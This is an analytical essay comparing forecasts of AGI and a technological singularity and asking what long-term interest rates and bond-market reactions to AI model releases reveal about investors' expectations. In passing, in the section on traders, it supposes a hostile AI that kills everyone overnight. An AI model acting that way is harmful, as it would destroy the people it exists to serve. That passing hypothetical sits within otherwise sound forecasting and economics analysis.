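Two of the forecasts come from co-founders of Google DeepMind. Digg reported the one Shane Legg gave on 25 November, and Kanchwala (2026) reports Demis Hassabis's in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out his own view on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and two weeks later he published a debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil forecast slower progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest forecast from the team behind *AI 2027*. Crowd and expert opinion come from Metaculus'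 *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a public forecasting question with about 1,900 forecasters, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI": an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years, so by 2028 or 2029 |
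| Lifland and colleagues | "Superhuman AI Researcher": a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | "Top-Expert-Dominating AI": better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | One system that passes several tests, including a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges and the assembly of a model car | Median April 2030 |
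| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

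Hassabis has proposed a demanding test for his version. A model trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A system could meet Legg's standard and still fall far short of this one.

The expert panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. They gave an 80% chance that it arrives at all, which lowers the overall chance by 2039 to 20% and moves the median to the late 2050s. These dates are also for when most panel members would agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after it arrives.

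The panel answered in April and May, before most of this year's results in mathematics. It also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people up to three or four hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured one model at three hours and six minutes. The panel's dates would probably be earlier if it answered today, but how much earlier is a guess.

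Another question in the same survey, closer to the idea of a singularity, used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of human beings at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. So a typical expert on the panel considers a singularity by 2040 unlikely but plausible.

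In early 2025, the median forecast on the Metaculus question that Barnett opened in 2020 was April 2030, with half the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. By October 2025 the median had moved to October 2033, and it has now returned to April 2030. A median that moves three and a half years later and back within two years is not a precise estimate, and the width of the distribution is more informative than its midpoint.

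### How the authors of "AI 2027" moved their dates

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains that the scenario's timeline was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing. By publication, the team's medians were later than the scenario's dates. The scenario was still near what most of them considered the most likely outcome, which is possible because a distribution with a long tail of late dates has its median later than its peak.

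In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027.

A single figure for the pace of progress hides large differences between measures. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI had sped up research by only 17% as much as the scenario predicted at that point. The scenario's team replied that a real-world measure, the leading companies' revenue, had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. Both points are right, but the speed-up of research matters more here because the rest of the scenario depends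 on it.

METR's November estimate, which found faster progress at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI, led the group to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher sooner. In August Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. Now all the authors expect one in 2027. They infer from METR's report that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

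When a measurement gives a result that is very unlikely under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose the chance of a true speed-up of this size was 4%, and that METR's method would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Then the report raises the chance only to 25%. If the August model was too confident and the starting figure should have been 20%, the same report raises it to 67%. The choice to doubt the model is reasonable given how rough it was, but the evidence behind that choice is largely not public.

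The update supports its new date with several methods. Extending the recent trend in the models' research judgment gives the second half of 2027, extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These methods share much of their input, so their agreement is weaker support than if they were independent. The August update concedes that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards parameters that confirmed their existing views.

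The forecasts also assume that no one deliberately slows AI development. Someone who thinks a pause is fairly likely should expect later dates than the published ones, even if they accept every number in the model.

### Why capable people disagree

Some of the spread, perhaps including part of the gap between Legg's date and Erdil's, comes from differences in definition. The wording of a question also matters. The expert panel's first report in 2025 appeared to show that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but panel members had estimated what share of the panel would choose that description. They could expect a scenario to get 23% of the votes even if they all thought it had almost no chance of winning. The discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error.

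But people who answer the same question with the same definition still differ. In the panel's first report, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the cases people choose for comparison. Someone who compares AI with electricity will expect a slow transition, because factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. Someone who starts from the benchmarks of the last two years will get a date before 2030. Someone else might start from seventy years of failed predictions of AI and distrust both forecasts. Each comparison is sensible, and the data don't determine which is best, because the question is whether AI will be an exception.

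People usually learn to choose good comparisons by making mistakes, but AGI forecasters have little chance to do this. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether it rained, while an AGI forecaster gets no direct feedback until AGI arrives and can explain away most indirect feedback. If benchmarks rise quickly and the economy doesn't change, for example, one forecaster sees the start of an explosion and another sees proof that benchmarks don't matter.

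Selection also distorts the range of published forecasts. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, points out that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to make public predictions than those who thought it was distant. They are probably also more likely to work at an AI company, so a poll of the staff there will lean early for reasons other than inside knowledge. But the staff do have inside knowledge, so a sceptic can't dismiss their forecasts because of selection alone.

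Company heads have a financial interest in being believed, because investors who expect AGI soon will pay more for a share of it. This is a good reason to discount their forecasts, though perhaps not by much, given their recent record. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon provide a sharper test. The term means, among other things, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for committing itself, spells out what would have to happen along the way, and concludes that the prediction will probably fail. Financial ties to an AI company do not always lead to early forecasts, since one of the most sceptical on record has a co-author who worked at OpenAI.

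### Multiplying down to less than one per cent

That forecast comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). It lists ten things that must all happen by 2043, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities.

| Group | Steps and their probabilities | Together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | AGI algorithms exist (60%); AI learns faster than humans do (40%) | 24% |
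| Hardware | Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent (16%); cheap, good robots (60%); enough chips and power (46%) | 4.4% |
| No derailment | By regulation (70%), delay that AI itself causes (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%), depression (95%) | 38% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. Ted Sanders had an excellent record in forecasting competitions, and the paper acknowledges its main weakness, which is that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even a 50% result would require a probability of about 93% for each step, and few people would be comfortable giving odds that high for anything twenty years away.

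Forecasts that multiply a long chain of probabilities have gone wrong before. In August 2015 Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get roughly 2%, but Trump won. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later called this kind of reasoning the *multiple-stage fallacy*. A candidate who survives the first three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the fourth should be much better than they looked at the start.

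People can easily underestimate this effect. Suppose a project has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is about 3%. Now suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance for each step, or hard, with a 10% chance for each. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is now about 30%. Each success is evidence that the problem is easy, so the second step has an 82% chance if the first succeeds, and the third has an 89% chance if the first two succeed.

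Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they took account of this. Their estimates for chip factories and power plants, for instance, assume a world already building them much faster than today. But their probabilities fall from 60% to 40% to 16% over the first three steps. That could be right if the later steps are intrinsically harder, as they argue. Even so, if AI can learn any job faster than a person does, they give it only a 16% chance of becoming cheap, with all that AI available to work on the problem. They doubt that AI could help much, since the energy efficiency of chips is running into physical limits.

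The 16% depends on the paper's estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report on the computing power of the brain for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match it. The paper's estimate is at least 100,000 times higher, a much larger difference than the roughly 100-fold gain in hardware efficiency it forecasts over 15 years. A reader who sides with Carlsmith might raise the 16% to 80%. Also raising the two software steps to 90% and 80% brings the overall probability to 6%. So the paper's claim that it is hard to get above 10% holds even with quite optimistic figures for software, as long as one accepts the list of steps.

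The list of steps is the weaker part. The paper describes the steps as generic, chosen to leave room for many kinds of AI. But it defines transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable human work, at human cost or less and at scale, so every route it counts has to include cheap robots and a huge expansion of chips and power. A singularity-style transition could start with AI that speeds up research, and the robots could come later. Without the three hardware steps, the paper's own figures multiply to 9%. And if some other route has a 10% chance, the total is at least 10%, however small the product for the main route.

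The argument is therefore a good reason to expect a long delay between very capable AI and a transformed physical economy. It doesn't show that very capable AI is unlikely, and the paper forecasts "stunning advancements" over the twenty years. The same objection applies to the calculation in the previous section, where four premises at 80% each gave 41%. If evidence for the first premise also supports the second, the later figures should be higher than 80%.

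### Holding two models at once

A forecaster who can't decide between a fast model and a slow one can average their forecasts, weighting each by how credible it seems. If the fast model gives an 80% chance of a singularity-style transition by the end of 2030, the slow model gives 10%, and the two seem equally credible, the combined forecast is 45%.

If 2030 then ends without a transition, the forecaster should trust the fast model less, because it assigned that outcome a 20% chance while the slow model assigned it 90%. Multiplying each model's starting weight by the chance it assigned gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the fast model and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the slow one. The weight on the fast model therefore falls from 50% to 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%. This result depends on the forecaster's starting weights.

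| Weight on the fast model now | Chance of a transition by the end of 2030 | Weight on the fast model if none comes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 24% | 5% |
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 80% | 66% | 47% |
| 95% | 77% | 81% |

The last row shows how a confident believer can keep believing after the date passes without breaking any rule of probability, though this is legitimate only if the 95% was justified to begin with. The combined forecast of 45% describes someone who thinks the next four years will probably be either very eventful or fairly ordinary but doesn't know which, and nobody holding either model would recognise it as a compromise.

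Evidence that arrives before 2030 should also change the weights. If an acceleration like the one at Anthropic had a 50% chance under the fast model and a 10% chance under the slow model, observing it would raise the weight on the fast model from 50% to 83%, and the combined forecast to 68%. If doubts about the measurement reduced the ratio of those chances from 5:1 to 2:1, the forecast would rise only to 57%.

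Real weights are harder to choose, but multiplying three probabilities gives an idea of the range. Someone might give a 60% chance that AI can do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028, a 50% chance that, if so, the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating, and a 70% chance that, if both happen, progress departs from earlier rates by the end of 2030. Together these give 21%. More optimistic figures of 80%, 70% and 80% give 45%, and more sceptical ones of 40%, 40% and 50% give 8%. All of these seem defensible on the present evidence. To get above 90%, each of the three would have to be about 97%, and nobody has evidence that strong about the feedback, whose direction is still disputed. To get below 1%, the three would have to average about 21%, which is hard to reconcile with what AI has done this year in mathematics and programming.

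The evidence therefore supports a wide distribution, with roughly a 10% to 45% chance of a singularity-style transition by the end of 2030 and substantial probability on the 2040s, later decades and never. A narrower forecast is reasonable for a near-term milestone on a measured trend, such as the length of software task that AI can complete next year, but not for the singularity, because no forecaster has shown that they can predict its year.

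The fast model can be tested well before 2030. If it implies a 70% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 and the slow model implies 10%, someone who began by giving the two models equal weight should lower the fast model's weight to 25% when 2027 ends without one.

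## What interest rates should do if people expect a singularity

Forecasters lose little when their dates turn out wrong. People who lend money for thirty years have more to lose, and what they expect to happen in that time affects the interest rate they will accept. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that long-term interest rates therefore reveal whether investors expect transformative AI soon, and that investors do not. They turned the post into a paper later that year, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), and revised it in June 2026. The argument has four premises:

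1. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save.
2. If people save less, lenders become scarcer and long-term real interest rates rise.
3. Financial markets combine investors' beliefs into prices that are hard to beat.
4. Long-term real rates are low.

The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and 2.75% in March 2026. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin described the 2026 rate as the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms.

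This test is attractive partly because good and bad outcomes push the interest rate in the same direction. Shares in an AI company, by contrast, would be worth a lot if AI brought huge profits and nothing if it killed everyone. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite the argument in a Brookings paper and note that Federal Reserve policymakers are debating what AI will do to interest rates.

### The formula

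The first two premises come from a standard result in economics:

*r* = ρ + *h* + γμ − ½γ²σ²

- *r* is the yearly real interest rate over the life of a loan.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting a year even if nothing else changes.
- *h* is the yearly risk of extinction. Lenders want compensation for the chance that nobody will be there to collect.
- γ (gamma) is aversion to uneven consumption. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.
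- μ (mu) is the average yearly growth of consumption, measured in logarithms so that the growth of successive years adds up.
- σ (sigma) is the uncertainty about that growth, measured as a standard deviation.

The term γμ represents consumption smoothing. Someone who expects to be rich in 2050 would rather spend now, so a borrower has to offer a higher interest rate to get a loan. The last term represents precautionary saving. An extra dollar matters most if things go badly, so people who are unsure how rich they will be save more, and the rate falls. With γ at 1, this effect lowers the rate by 0.02 percentage points when the uncertainty is 2 points, and by 2 points when the uncertainty is 20 points.

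Chow and colleagues use the same formula, except that they include extinction risk in ρ. The formula assumes that everyone has the same prospects, and much of the dispute is about that assumption.

### A thirty-year bond

The *yield* on a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it to the end. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, there is no extinction risk, and everyone is sure that consumption will grow by 2% a year over those 30 years, the yield is 1% + 2% = 3%.

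Now suppose everyone is sure that growth will jump to 10% after year ten. Average growth over the 30 years is then (10 × 2% + 20 × 10%) / 30, or about 7.3%, and the yield is about 8.3%, which would be easy to notice.

If the jump has only a 50% chance of happening, the yield is about 4.7%. This is below the midpoint of the two yields, about 5.7%, because the odds apply to the bond's price and not to its yield. A payment of $100 in 30 years is worth $40.66 today if growth stays at 2% and $8.21 if growth jumps. The average is $24.43, and a bond at that price yields 4.7%. Most of the bond's value comes from the future in which growth stays at 2% and its owner is still fairly poor and needs the money.

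| Chance of the jump | 30-year yield | Simple average of the two yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| 75% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| 100% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Long-term interest rates rise more when investors go from seeing a 90% chance of a singularity to being certain of it than when they go from seeing no chance to seeing a 25% chance. These rates are therefore a good way to tell whether investors are nearly certain of a singularity, but a poor way to tell whether they consider it a serious possibility.

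Faster growth after the jump makes little difference to the yield. If growth were so fast that $100 no longer mattered to anyone, the payment would be worthless in a boom, the average price would fall to $20.33, and the yield would rise only to 5.3%. A 50% chance of extinction within the 30 years gives the same yield, because the payment also has a 50% chance of being worthless. In general, a chance *p* that the payment will be worthless raises the yield by −ln(1 − *p*)/30.

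In the original post, Chow and colleagues used a 2022 forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which the yearly chance of transformative AI rises from 2% to 4%. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would kill everyone and growth of 30% a year if it did not. Their model gives a 30-year interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without any prospect of transformative AI. Raising the chance that the AI is deadly from 0% to 100% increases the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because at 30% growth, money received long after the transition is worth almost nothing today even if everyone survives.

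According to the post, if the yearly chance of transformative AI is constant, a 50% chance of it arriving within ten years raises the 30-year interest rate by 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance within five years raises it by 13 points. The yearly chance is about 7% in the first case and 13% in the second, so the increase in the interest rate roughly equals the yearly chance.

These figures assume that the yearly chance stays the same afterwards. At a hazard rate of 13%, the chance that no transition comes within 30 years is less than 2%. If a believer adds a 20% chance that it never comes, the rise cannot exceed 5.4 points, however early they expect it in the other 80% of cases. Modest doubt about whether the singularity is possible therefore removes more than half of the rise.

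### Evidence from 89 countries

If the formula is right, real rates should be higher where people expect faster growth. Earlier studies often found little sign of this. Chow and colleagues blame the way those studies measured real rates, which relied on past inflation to estimate expected inflation. They instead used yields on inflation-linked bonds, which are already real rates because the bonds' payments rise with prices. For a larger sample, they subtracted professional forecasters' ten-year inflation expectations from ordinary bond yields, using surveys that covered 89 countries. They also adjusted for the risk of government default.

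They then compared changes in these rates with changes in the growth that forecasters expected over the next ten years. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on the estimate, with an average of 0.53. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in the changes in rates.

The 0.53 is an estimate of γ in the formula. If γ is 0.53 instead of 1, a 50% chance of the jump to 10% growth raises the 30-year yield by only 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 in the example above. The true value may well be higher, since noisy data tend to pull such estimates towards zero, and economists commonly use values from 0.5 to 5.

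The data also provide little evidence about very large changes in expected growth. To reduce noise, the study left out cases where expected GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point between two surveys. Most of its results hold when those cases are included, but growth of 10% or 30% would be far outside anything the forecasters were considering.

In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates were also followed by faster actual growth over the next ten years. The same was true over 15 and 20 years in the United States and Britain, the only two of the four with data on such long-term rates. The periods overlap and the four economies tend to move together, so this is much less evidence than the number of data points suggests. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the 2026 revision still finds a link between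 real rates and both expected and actual growth.

There is almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates. The nearest evidence concerns individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people there saved more and invested more in education. Wars and financial crises are a poor guide because people who survive them need their savings. Fear of such disasters can therefore lower real rates, while fear of extinction should raise them.

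### Whether traders would correct a wrong price

The third premise is that investors' beliefs about AI would show up in bond prices. Chow and colleagues support it with two cases in which share prices seemed to reflect information the public lacked. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, share prices seem to have pointed to the firm responsible before any official finding. In the 1950s the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, while shares in producers of other candidate metals had not moved. He correctly concluded that the bombs used lithium, and his employer, the RAND Corporation, suppressed his paper.

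In both stories somebody already knew the answer, whereas nobody knows the date of the singularity. Traders who are good at judging companies can also prove it many times, and they end up managing more money, so their opinions affect prices more. A trader with excellent judgment about the singularity has had no comparable way to get rich from it.

A trader who thinks long-term rates are too low can still bet on a rise by borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back for less if rates go up. A rise of three percentage points cuts the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years by about 45%. The post estimates that a rise of that size in long-term rates would be worth about $1 trillion in the market for US government debt alone, and it is hard to believe that every hedge fund would ignore that much money.

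But the bet pays off only when other investors change their minds. If rates fall first, the trader may run out of money while waiting. If a hostile AI kills everyone overnight, the trade never pays. Chow and colleagues reply that this last objection requires two unusual beliefs, that the transition will come almost without warning and that markets will miss it until then. That reply is good if the trader expects several years of visible acceleration. It is weaker if the expected date is 2045, because other investors might not react until the 2040s and few funds would let a trader lose money for that long.

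A believer can gain from borrowing even if no one else changes their mind. In the post's example, someone who sees a 50% chance of human extinction next year borrows $10 at no interest and expects to repay $5 on average. The loan would be attractive even at 90% interest. If enough believers could borrow on such terms, they would push rates up. But ordinary households cannot borrow large sums for 30 years at anything like the government's rate.

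Anyone who tests whether market prices are right has to assume a model of what the right prices would be. The economist Eugene Fama described this problem in 1970, and it would remain even if markets were perfectly efficient. So low rates might mean that investors don't expect a transition, that they are mistaken, or that the formula doesn't describe how they would respond to one.

### Growth that leaves people wanting to save

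Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quotes an objection of the third kind from the writer Nicholas Decker. "Economic growth", Decker argues, is not one thing. It can mean more of the same goods for the same effort, or it can mean goods that nobody could buy before. If AI mainly improves what money can buy, a dollar may be more useful in the future than it is now, and people who expect AI will save more. Suppose someone believes that a treatment for ageing will go on sale in 2045 at a high price. That person has a strong reason to save today, even if they also expect to be rich by then. (Tyler Cowen, one of the blog's two main authors, predicted in a 2024 column that a true AI boom would raise real rates for a considerable time.)

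This objection concerns γ, which is how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If new goods keep an extra dollar as valuable as before, the term γμ is zero, and the yield in the bond example is 1% whether growth is 2%, 10% or 30%. If an extra dollar becomes more valuable, the yield falls below 1%.

Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could have this effect, and mention another exception. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that raises everyone's consumption equally makes no one more satisfied and gives no one a reason to save less. In both cases the risk of extinction would still raise rates. So someone who expects AI to bring wonderful new products and little danger can reasonably dismiss low rates as evidence against a coming singularity, but someone who expects extinction can't dismiss them on these grounds.

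New goods probably wouldn't cancel the whole effect. A household that expects to be ten times richer could probably afford the new treatment without having saved for it, unless the price rose along with incomes. The objection is strongest for goods that stay scarce and very expensive.

### Two models, two opposite answers

The economist Caleb Maresca has written two papers on how expecting transformative AI would affect interest rates. In the first, he finds that rates would rise even more than Chow and colleagues expect, and in the second, that they would fall.

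The first, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), models an economy in which AI replaces all human labour when it arrives. Each household then receives a share of the AI labour in proportion to the capital it owns at that moment. As the financial newsletter Blockworks explains, if only AIs work, people can make money only by owning a piece of them. Households therefore race to build up capital before AI arrives, without knowing when that will be.

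Maresca calculated interest rates under two forecasts of that date, one based on Cotra's estimates and the other on Metaculus, and compared them with rates in a version without a race.

| | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra dates, no race | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra dates, race | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus dates, no race | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus dates, race | 16.34% | 12.47% |

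Without the race for AI labour, the one-year interest rate hardly moves, because a year is too short for even 30% growth to make anyone rich. The race raises the rate because AI might arrive next year, and a household that had lent out its money would miss its share of AI labour. Only capital brings a claim on that labour, so a bond has to pay much more than capital does before anyone will hold it.

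This model contradicts the first premise of the original argument but supports its conclusion. Households expect to be far richer, but they start by saving about 80% of what they produce. Without the race, they would run down their capital for the first few years. This saving lowers the return on capital, while the interest rate on bonds stays high. Nobody gets ahead because everyone saves equally, and they would all have been better off agreeing not to race.

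Maresca concedes that an 80% saving rate is extreme, and it rests on extreme assumptions. All households start with the same wealth and beliefs, so nobody lends to anyone, and the interest rate is the rate at which nobody wants to lend or borrow. Owning bonds also doesn't increase a household's share of AI labour. If AI arrived with some warning, a real bondholder could sell and buy shares in AI companies, though perhaps at a terrible price.

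The second model drops the assumption that households are alike. In it, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The *equity premium*, the extra return that shares offer over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. The effect on bond yields is small and negative at every maturity.

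In Andrews and Farboodi's account, AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets. Others own few such assets and depend on their wages, which AI may make less valuable. If their saving sets the price of safe bonds, the interest rate depends on the growth of their consumption rather than that of the whole economy. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, a saver who expects to consume 1% less each year will accept a real return of zero, even if total output is growing by 11% a year. If the saver is also unsure of keeping a job, the rate can be lower still.

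Whether interest rates rise or fall therefore depends on whether the people who price safe bonds expect to share in the gains from AI. In the first model, everyone owns capital and ends up with an equal share. In the second, the gains go mainly to others, and a safe bond protects its owner against becoming one of the losers.

Incomplete markets alone do not make faster expected growth lower interest rates. In a model that Chow and colleagues discuss, people cannot insure their wages, so everyone saves more. This lowers the interest rate by a fixed amount, but faster growth still raises it as much as before. The rate falls only if the prospect of AI makes the keenest savers poorer or more worried.

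Their original post anticipated part of this objection, arguing that investors influence prices in proportion to their wealth, so a newly rich minority would dominate the bond market, and that 30% growth would have to benefit everyone. The claim about growth is an assumption about politics as much as economics, and nothing guarantees it. The claim about wealth is stronger. People who expect to get rich from AI should want to borrow at a safe rate near zero and buy shares that return more than 20%, which would push the safe rate up. The second model's result requires something to limit this borrowing, such as fear of a crash or lenders who refuse to lend more.

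The gains could also lower rates without making anyone poorer. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which an AI boom enriches people who save a larger share of their income as they get wealthier. Their extra saving pushes interest rates down.

The second model's assumptions about ownership seem closer to the present economy than the first's, since many people have wages to lose and few can buy shares in private AI companies. But neither model establishes whether expecting a singularity should raise or lower interest rates.

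### How much a low rate rules out

If the standard formula is right, and the transition would make later money worthless through either abundance or extinction, the rule from the bond example can turn a yield into a probability. The calculation also requires an estimate of what the yield would be if nobody expected AI to change anything. For the 2.75% yield of March 2026, the probability varies enormously with that estimate.

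| 30-year real rate without AI | Part of the 2.75% due to AI | Implied chance of a transition within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 0.25 points | 7% |
| 1.75% | 1 point | 26% |
| 0% | 2.75 points | 56% |

Nobody knows which row is correct. The model in the original post gives a rate of 2.8% without AI, which would mean that AI adds nothing to the observed rate, but the actual rate was below zero as recently as March 2022. *What Next for r\*?* (Rachel, 2025) estimates that changes in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the underlying real rate in advanced economies by about 5 points over half a century. Changes that large can easily hide a one-point effect of AI.

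If the formula holds, the test does rule out that investors as a group believe in a 50% chance of a transition within ten years, with the same yearly chance afterwards. That would imply an 88% chance within 30 years, far above even the last row. But they could still believe in a substantial chance of an early transition. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 would on its own add at most 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 45% chance at most 2 points. In his interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin took rates as strong evidence against 30% growth any time soon, but conceded that even 5% growth, which would be astonishing for the United States, would be hard to detect in them.

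High rates would not be clear evidence of belief either. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, which pushes rates up even if no lender expects a singularity. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that weaker housing investment was offsetting this pressure in August. If house building recovers while the data centre boom continues, long-term real rates could rise without any change in investors' beliefs about the singularity.

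## What bond markets have done as AI advanced

Economists disagree about whether the prospect of a singularity should raise or lower interest rates. The standard formula predicts a rise, because people who expect to become rich or die soon have less reason to save, while Maresca's second model predicts a fall. The way rates respond to AI news offers some evidence. Long-term US yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models, even though they have risen a good deal over the same years.

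### Thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds (TIPS) changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and from 30 days before to 30 after.

Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a model's release. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a bond with a single payment in 20 years by about 2%. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. News may have leaked, since AI companies often let outsiders try a model early, and METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But the early start could also mean that something unrelated to AI was moving yields.

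The windows overlap heavily, since thirty windows of 61 trading days total 1,830 days and the period has only about 800. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that divides each day's change in yields among all the releases whose windows include that day, assuming that their effects add up.

Inflation reports, central bank decisions and bank failures also move yields, so the pattern could be luck. The study uses two main tests to check this:

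- The **permutation test** replaces the real release dates with random trading days from the same years and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. If yields fell more around the real dates than around almost all the random ones, luck is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that a release was equally likely on any trading day within a year. That is doubtful if companies react to their competitors, and xAI and Google did release models on consecutive days in November 2025.
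- The **time-shift test** leaves the release dates as they were, clusters included, and slides the whole history of yields past them by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It assumes that yields behaved in much the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, which excludes the eight most recent dates.

Each test produces a *p-value*, the chance of seeing a change at least as large if the releases had nothing to do with yields. Andrews and Farboodi tested many maturities, and some would look significant by chance, so they also calculated p-values corrected for this. They then split the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around each release.

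| Releases | Test | Corrected p-value, 15-day window | Corrected p-value, 30-day window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift (22 dates usable) | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 where the forecast moved earlier | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 where the forecast moved earlier | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where the forecast moved later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
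| 13 where the forecast moved later | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For all 30 releases together, only one of the four p-values is that low. Testing two windows also makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. Doubling the smaller p-value from each test to correct for this gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The evidence that yields fall around AI releases in general is therefore suggestive but not strong.

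The evidence is better for the 17 releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner, which account for almost all of the decline in yields. In the short window, yields also tended to fall further when the Metaculus date moved forward by a larger amount. The correlation was 0.61 for 10-year TIPS, but it was much weaker in the long window.

If good news about AI lowers yields, disappointing news should raise them, but it didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 "disappointing" releases were not really bad news. Around those releases, the probability on another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for the other 17. The explanation is reasonable, but it depends on a handful of early releases, because the probability had already passed 95% by autumn 2023.

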